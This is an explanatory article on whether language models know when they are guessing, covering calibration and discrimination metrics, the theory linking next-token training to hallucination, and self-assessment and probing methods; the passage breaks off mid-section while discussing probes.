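# Whether language models know when they are guessing: calibration, confidence and abstention

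## What calibration and abstention mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer in the same fluent prose whether or not they have the facts, and when they don't, they often produce a hallucination, which is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Researchers have been asking whether anything in a model or its output shows how likely an answer is to be right, and whether the model can use that information to decide when not to answer. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence are right. Abstention is declining to answer because the model doesn't know the answer or because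 the question has none.

### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Most English words take about one token each. Other languages often need more. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook's example, after the words "so long and thanks for", the probability is 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the".

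The software produces text by picking a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), appending it and running the network again on the longer text. Once it has added "all", for example, "the" has a probability of 0.77. It repeats these steps for every token. Because each pick is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A model answers questions by the same process. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by their answers. But it assigns these probabilities to tokens rather than to whole claims. The 0.44 for "all" doesn't reflect doubt about any fact, since several words would fit equally well. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example where the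 spread of probabilities does reflect ignorance. The next word after "I went out with my friend Mr." must be a surname, but nothing in the text indicates which one. Researchers therefore need further steps to turn token probabilities into a confidence in an answer, and they don't all use the same ones.

The probabilities come from the network's weights, which are numbers that developers set by training. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In an explainer on next-token prediction, Raschka calculates that the penalty is about 0.69 when the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. He also notes that this objective supplies no labels for factual correctness. The network is therefore trained to predict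 false sentences in the text in the same way as true ones.

Pretraining produces a base model. It can continue any text, but the AI company Anthropic warns in its documentation that such models "are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". Post-training, which is everything done afterwards, turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good responses; preference alignment, where it learns to produce whichever of two responses people or another model preferred; and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics.

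### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most existing benchmarks already provide both. Correctness is easy to judge when a question has one short answer or a program can be tested, but much harder to judge for an essay, which may be partly right. The confidence score can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, activity inside the network or the model's own words ("I am 80% sure"). Any such measure that tracks correctness is a confidence signal. Different signals can disagree about the same answer, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without the signal used.

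Suppose a model answers 20 questions. To ten of its answers it attaches a confidence of 90%, and seven of those are right. To the other ten it attaches 60%, and six are right. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

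ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.10, all of it from overconfidence.

The measured error depends on the choice of bins. If eight of the 60% answers had been right instead of six, the model would be underconfident in that bin and overconfident in the other, and its error would be 0.20. With all 20 answers in a single bin, however, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so the error would be zero.

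A deeper limitation is that a model can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to trust. Suppose a different model gives the same 20 answers, with 65% confidence in each. Thirteen of the 20 (65%) are right, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, which is the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute level of the numbers.

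The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. In the example, 13 right and 7 wrong answers make 91 pairs. The right answer has 90% and the wrong one 60% in 28 pairs, the reverse is true in 18, and the other 45 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 50.5 out of 91, or about 0.55, so the model's two confidence levels, though far apart, barely separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave every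 answer 65% confidence, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the 20 answers is 0.245.

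It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. For an answer with a true chance q of being right and a reported confidence p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the reported confidence, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the average penalty is lowest when the report is honest. Using the absolute difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% confidence and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

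*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are overall). Here the first adds 0.02, the second takes off 0.0025, and the third, which depends only on 13 of the 20 answers being right, adds 0.2275. Changing the confidence attached to the same 20 answers gives these results:

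| Confidence attached to the 20 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 60% on ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% on all | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% on ten, 60% on ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The uninformative 65% gets a better Brier score than the original model, because the original's overconfidence hurts its score more than its slight discrimination helps. Relabelling the 90% answers as 70% removes the overconfidence penalty and leaves the ranking unchanged. An operator with a record of past answers can do this from outside the model, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Relabelling cannot add discrimination if it keeps the scores in the same order.

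Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment, since a model could inflate all its confidence scores by the same amount without changing its AUROC. This objection is fair when a system acts on the score itself, for instance by sending an email whenever confidence exceeds 90%. But only the ranking of the scores matters when choosing which tenth of a batch of answers a person should check.

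Developers seldom publish either figure for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks, but no calibration results in any of the reports. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was an earlier exception.

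### Accuracy and coverage when a model may abstain

Evaluating a model that can abstain requires measuring its coverage, the share of questions it answers, as well as its accuracy on those questions. If the model in the example answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 65%. If it answers only at 90% confidence, its coverage falls to 50% and its accuracy rises to 70%. Plotting accuracy against coverage for different confidence cut-offs gives an accuracy-coverage curve. With a good confidence signal, accuracy rises steeply as coverage falls. The model whose confidence is always 65% has no meaningful curve, because any cut-off makes it answer either all the questions or none. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

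Measurement gets more complicated when a test also contains questions that no one should answer. Suppose a model takes a test with 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. It gets 50 of the answerable questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 10. It declines 8 of the unanswerable questions and invents answers to the other 12. The model has answered 82 of the 100 questions, so its coverage is 82%, and 50 of those 82 answers, or 61%, are right. It over-abstains on 10 of the 80 answerable questions, or 12.5%.

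Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, counts only the questions labelled unanswerable, which gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also counts the 20 wrong answers to answerable questions, which gives 8 out of 40, or 20%. Both definitions are sensible, but comparing abstention recall between papers can mislead by a factor of two. Recognising abstentions also introduces error, because they come as free text. *AbstentionBench* uses another language model to recognise them, and that model was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by hand.

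### Kinds of uncertainty and reasons to abstain

Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, and more training data or a document containing the answer would reduce it. It is aleatoric when it comes from the question itself, and no further information would remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where nothing a model could learn would improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

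A model that does not know an answer tends to spread its probability over many candidates. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model that knows the answer tends to do the same if the question is ambiguous or the answer has several correct wordings. Standard calibration measures do not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude for language models, though useful as a foundation. The criticism has some force, since a vague question about an obscure person involves both kinds at once.

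The distinction still matters for what a model should do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention for aleatoric uncertainty and retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty. This division seems too simple, because "fifty per cent" is a complete answer to the question about the coin, and a model that lacks a fact and cannot look it up has little choice but to abstain.

A more practical approach starts with the situations in which a definite answer would be a mistake. In the simplest case, the fact exists but the model hasn't learned it, such as a private person's birthday that never appeared in the training text. Other questions can't be answered by anyone, such as how many people stood in a certain market square at noon on a certain day in 1300. Some rest on a false premise. If asked when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, a model should point out that she won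 two. Others leave out a detail the answer depends on. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

*AbstentionBench* has six categories, which the benchmark's creators call neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They are unknown answers, false premises, missing context, answers that may have changed since training, personal opinion, and unclear user intention. These categories mostly describe the question rather than what a particular model knows. "Answer unknown" means unknown to everyone, so a recorded fact that the model doesn't know falls outside the categories unless the fact is recent. Wen and colleagues treat the model's own knowledge as a separate ground for abstaining.

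The right response also varies. The model should say "I don't know" to the question about the missing birthday, correct the false premise, and ask the dog owner a question in return. Kirichenko and colleagues count all of these as abstention, along with partial answers that the model identifies as partial.

Refusal, by contrast, means declining to answer for reasons of policy or safety. An assistant that refuses to explain how to embezzle money may know the answer. Wen and colleagues count such cases as abstention, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues treat them separately. Separating the two makes measurement clearer, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often does not by itself make it better at recognising the limits of its knowledge.

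### Signal, behaviour and guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a term from statistics, another an investment fund, and the third a group-buying scheme. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained or asked for context.

An answer like that can arise in two ways. The network may contain nothing that distinguishes an invented expansion from a remembered one, which leaves the model no basis for abstaining. Or it may contain a usable confidence signal that the model does not act on. These problems have different remedies, so we need to ask both whether a signal exists and whether it governs what the model does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when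 uncertain, but this holds only to the extent that the uncertainty is detectable and the model responds to it.

Writers use "guess" in a narrower and a wider sense. Kalai and colleagues write that models, like students in a hard exam, "guess rather than admit uncertainty". In this narrower sense, a model guesses when it lacks an answer but gives one anyway. Jurafsky and Martin use the wider sense when they compare pretraining to a game devised by Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the correct piece after each mistake. Astral Codex Ten likewise describes the entire training process as "based on guessing (the polite term is 'prediction')". In the wider sense, "Darwin" and the three expansions of PGGB are all guesses, although the model has seen "Darwin" many times and made up the expansions. Whether "guess" is the right word for either depends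 on what counts as a guess, including whether computing a probability does.

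## How next-token training sets a model's probabilities and produces false answers

For each token in the training text, the pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. This loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, pushes a base model towards calibrated probabilities. The same pressure leads the model to state falsehoods about facts that its training text left out.

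### Why log loss rewards calibrated probabilities

Suppose that a certain kind of context comes up many times in the training text. One continuation follows it 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives the common continuation a probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

| Probability given to the common continuation | Loss when it occurs | Loss when the other occurs | Average loss |
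|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Raising the predicted probability of the more common continuation from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.31 nats seven times out of ten, but raises it by 1.79 nats the other three times. The overconfident model therefore has a higher average loss than one that treats the two continuations as equally likely.

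The slope of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. The same calculation works for any frequency, so predicting the true frequency always gives the lowest average loss. Log loss is thus a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The Brier penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual token approaches zero, so pretraining penalizes confident errors very heavily.

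The loss also depends on the whole distribution, not just the model's top choice. If developers scored only whether the most probable token was right, a model that gave the common continuation a probability of 0.51 would score the same as one that gave it 0.99. Both would be right 70% of the time, and training would not push the probability toward 0.70.

A network can't count continuations this way because most long passages occur only once, so it has to treat similar contexts alike. Its probabilities can therefore match the frequencies across a group of contexts that it doesn't distinguish, yet still be wrong for each context in the group.

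### Evidence that base models are calibrated

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated on question answering, despite their high accuracy. At Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues got much better results with larger models and a different format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on several collections of multiple-choice questions. Each prompt listed the options with letters, and the probability of each letter served as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, even on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

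The letters mattered because they reduced each answer to a single token. Without them, the probability of a right answer would be split among "Washington", "George Washington" and many other wordings. Calibration also improved in larger models and when the prompt began with a few worked examples. It got significantly worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above". Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated, but dividing all their token scores by a suitable constant before the softmax largely corrected this.

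OpenAI saw a similar change in GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated on questions with four options, but the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reprints the histograms that show this.

However, people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied open questions instead, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with up to 10,000 questions from each. They drew 50 answers to every question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model to group the factual answers. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers amounted to "Paris", its confidence was 70%. They then checked whether the answer in the largest group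 was correct.

They ran more than 650 evaluations of this kind on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Unlike in the 2022 result, size made no clear difference. The multiple-choice format used in 2022 may explain this, since small models may be unable to match an answer to its letter.

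Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by extending the argument about log loss from tokens to meanings. If a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer would reduce the loss. Good training should already have made such a simple improvement. The improvement requires the network to have information, before it produces the first token, about how its answers will divide between meanings. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They don't prove that pretraining finds all the easy improvements, although they offer partial theoretical support for this.

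The explanation implies that calibration should fail when a model can't predict its own answer from the question alone. It did fail when base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common of a model's 50 final answers was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was much lower than its accuracy, so the models were underconfident. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

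In a more direct test of the idea, the researchers trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Calibration error was lower where the add-on predicted this distribution better. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, so it supports the proposed mechanism but does not prove it.

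A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B is consistent with this. The base model and a version trained on example responses with the same log loss as pretraining were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization. That form of preference alignment doesn't use the pretraining loss. Many of the other post-trained models in the study were overconfident.

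Calibration can also fail on text that the training loss didn't cover. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that image classifiers are often badly overconfident because their developers keep training for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models stop before the loss on new text rises. The researchers also expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, since its questions are unlike typical training text. They didn't test this, and the good results from 2022 on the same dataset used lettered options. A low loss also doesn't ensure true answers, because a model that repeats a misconception as often as writers do will have a low loss.

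### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and these figures are accurate over many similar questions. If the software always returns the more probable answer, 30% of its answers are false. If it samples instead, it returns each answer as often as its probability, so the share of right answers is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and 42% are false. In both cases the user sees one plain statement without the probabilities.

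Birthdays are a more extreme case. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text and nothing else hints at it, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but any date the model gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Always picking the most probable date doesn't help, because all the dates are equally probable. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained assistant, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

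The model could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this wherever the text normally gives a date. Suppose a sentence begins "Her birthday is" and is about someone the model has not encountered before. A model that spreads all its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of 5.9 nats when the actual date appears. A model that puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% over the dates has a loss of 8.2 nats, so the loss is lower for the model that would produce an invented date.

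Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not fully solve the problem of false answers. A writer who admits to not knowing a birthday is describing their own knowledge, which doesn't show whether the network has learned that birthday.

### From generating text to judging whether it is valid

Kalai and colleagues derive a general lower bound on a model's error rate from this reasoning by comparing generating text with classifying it. A model that produces only valid statements has implicitly sorted valid candidates from invalid ones, so if it can't sort them, it must generate some errors.

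They begin with a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. The training text contains no errors. They then set up a test that asks of each text, "Is it valid?" Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Theorem 1 states that

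err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Pure chance gives 1/2.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.
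- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total probability of those same texts in the training source.

The factor of two comes from errors above the cut-off. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

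The other misclassified items are valid texts below the cut-off. A calibrated model places about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training source does, so if such texts are common in the source, the model must place a lot of probability there too. There are at most |V| valid texts below the cut-off, and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they can take up only a little of the probability there, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors. Subtracting |V|/|E| allows for the valid texts' share, and subtracting δ allows for any difference between the model and its source.

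In the example of a single unknown birthday, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the actual rate of 364/365 is only slightly higher.

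The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues use log loss to argue that it should be. They consider multiplying the model's probability for every text above the cut-off by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they total one. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss equals the gap that δ measures. If the model gives those texts 0.8 in total and the training source gives them 0.7, the slope is 0.1, and slightly lowering their probability would reduce the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end its training with a small δ. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than full calibration because it concerns only one cut-off.

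### Facts that the training text contains only once

Theorem 1 doesn't give the number of facts a model will lack. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked this number to how many facts appear exactly once in training. The newer paper extends that result to models that respond to questions and can abstain.

The link comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a biologist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are from species caught only once. The estimated chance that the next butterfly will be from a new species is 20 out of 100. When many species have been caught only once, there are probably many others that haven't been caught yet.

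The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. A calibrated model also produces statements about these people's birthdays, and almost all of them are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

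The once-seen birthdays matter because their number indicates how many others are missing from the training data. The model can get the once-seen birthdays right, because in the theorem's idealised setting one mention is enough to learn a fact. Real networks may also fail to retain a fact they saw only once, which would add further errors.

The exact bound, Theorem 3 in the paper, is slightly lower than the share of once-seen facts. Write sr for this share, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

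err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With one billion examples, sr = 0.20, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With one million examples it falls to about 8%, because the term that allows for chance variation is much larger. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to the bound. With one billion examples, there is an efficient method with an error rate of at most about 20%.

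Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the share seen only once is practically zero. The bound is then below zero, so it places no limit on the model. This fits the observation that language models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy.

A book or article is typically listed on its author's web page and CV and cited in other papers, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database does.

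Their preprint gives a clearer case of a model unsuited to its task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it and problems that no practical amount of computing can solve.

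Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on the error rate, so only a calibrated base model with an error rate far below the share of facts seen once in training would count against it. Kalai and colleagues write that a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship. That study included experiments with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it and are far simpler than current language models.

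### What the theorems assume

Some of the simplifications make the conclusion stronger. The theorems assume error-free training text and, for arbitrary facts, a single way to write each answer. A model that makes errors under these conditions is likely to make more when its training text contains mistakes.

The 20% figure may not carry over to real use, because Theorem 3 also assumes that the questions people ask come from the same distribution as those in the training data. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and predicts even higher error rates when it doesn't hold. That will often be true, but if users mostly ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training data, the error rate could be well below the bound.

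Theorem 3 also covers only arbitrary facts, whose answers are random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays come close to this. Many other facts follow patterns, so a model can infer what language a particular Portuguese novelist wrote in without having read it. The bound also weakens when there are few possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the subtracted term 2/|E| equals 2, which makes the lower bound on the error rate negative and therefore uninformative.

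The framework counts each response as either valid or an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. It also leaves out ambiguous questions, where whether an answer is valid depends on something the user meant but didn't write.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI disputes several writers' claim that language models will always hallucinate, arguing that this is true only of base models, if at all. Its counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would model the training text very poorly, so pretraining would not produce it.

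This is consistent with Theorem 1, which holds for every language model but allows a low error rate when δ is large. For example, a model could learn every birthday in its training text and abstain on all others. If the missing birthdays account for 20% of the questions, and the training source always answers with a date, δ is 0.20. Subtracting δ from the bound cancels the 20% error rate it would otherwise require. The model has to depart from its source by the same amount to avoid these errors.

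Kalai and colleagues therefore write that aligned models, which should not hallucinate, should be poorly calibrated. This is true of calibration as δ measures it, which requires the model's probabilities to match the training text. The abstaining model could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, where confidence has to match accuracy, because it could be certain of every birthday it gives and right every time.

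Another objection is that calibration may not be the real cause of hallucination. Working in the 2023 framework, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, so giving up calibration would not by itself stop hallucination. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false because true statements are rare. If it concentrates on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones. Calibration leads to hallucination in this framework because a calibrated model must give some probability to facts it hasn't seen.

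The result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic, where a calculator can produce any number of new sums without an error. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text, and Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this doesn't define truth in terms of meaning. Their proof shows that miscalibration alone would not cure hallucination, but because of these limits it doesn't rule out a model that learns which new statements follow from what it has learned.

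They also tried a setting where the assumption fails. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. But n-gram models have little ability to learn general rules, so this result may not hold for current language models. Das and Srivastava leave that question open.

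OpenAI argues that false answers don't come only from producing text word by word, because the theorems apply to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, including one that produces whole documents at once. An awkward opening can make things worse, since a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has little choice but to add a date. But a model that hasn't learned the birthday would face the same uncertainty without that opening.

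Pretraining gives a model no feedback on whether statements are true. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination even in a model that continues to produce new statements.

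## Confidence signals inside the network

A network that has learned many facts may compute a signal that tracks which of them it can recall, even without feedback on what is true. Researchers look for this confidence signal in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a question and predicts the next token.

For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream and updates it through a few dozen layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result. Each head and MLP adds its output to the list, and the network computes its scores for the next token from the final list.

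Researchers can ask a model to judge its own answer, which requires no access to its activations. They can also train a classifier on the activations, or change the activations and observe what the model does. A classifier can show that the activations contain information about confidence, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether that information affects the answer.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

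Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from a model, put it back into the prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked the model whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True). As with lettered multiple-choice options, this is the probability of a single token.

They tried the method on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and Lambada, a task where the model supplies the last word of a passage. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination.

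Discrimination improved when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one of them. In one example, the model had to judge whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States after seeing the answers James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson. The extra answers helped more on tasks with short answers than on programs and worked solutions. Some of the benefit may come from the repetition of "Jefferson", since agreement between answers is itself a confidence signal.

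Answers from smaller models were easier for models of all sizes to judge than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers often lie near the boundary of what it would accept as valid. Self-judgment is also unreliable for common misconceptions, because a model that has learned one is likely to state it and then rate it as true.

### Training a network to predict its own success

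P(True) requires an answer to judge, but the same researchers also estimated P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", from the question alone. They added a small output, called a head, that reads the activations at the question's last token and produces one probability. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training with log loss moved the head's output for that question towards two-thirds.

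Kadavath and colleagues trained the entire network along with the head. P(IK) therefore shows what a network can learn to predict about itself, but not that the network already computed this before that training.

The table gives the AUROC of the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, after two kinds of training. The second kind used the first four tasks in the table. The head was not trained on the word problems in either case.

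| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A head trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well but was little better than chance on Lambada. Its calibration transferred even less reliably. On Lambada it gave low probabilities to questions in general, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. On arithmetic its Brier score was 0.194 despite the excellent ranking, and training on arithmetic and the other tasks cut this to 0.042.

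A head like this might only have learned which questions are hard for any model, such as those about obscure treaties. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. The heads were somewhat better at predicting their own model's success than the other's. The researchers also trained each head on the other model's results, and found a small effect suggesting that heads generalise better when trained on their own model's results. Part of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but general difficulty could account for much of the rest.

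P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant document, although they had trained the head on questions alone. It responded appropriately to good and bad hints for word problems too. A head that only recognised topics would not do this, because the question stayed the same. The head may still be estimating general difficulty, however, since a relevant document makes a question easier for any reader.

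The labels record whether the model answered correctly, which it can sometimes do by guessing. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe leaves the network's weights unchanged. Researchers run the model on many questions, save its activations at a chosen layer and token, and train a small classifier to predict whether each answer is right. In the simplest version, the predicted probability is

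p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into the range 0 to 1. The weights in w define a direction in the space of possible activations. A classifier this simple can't compute the answer itself, so good predictions mean the network has already made the relevant information easy to read.

How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four models from the Mistral and Llama families, which answered freely on ten datasets ranging from question answering to mathematics and sentiment analysis. VentureBeat reported that they found information about truthfulness concentrated in the exact answer tokens. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city on the east coast", the best place to probe is therefore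 "Sydney" rather than the end of the sentence.

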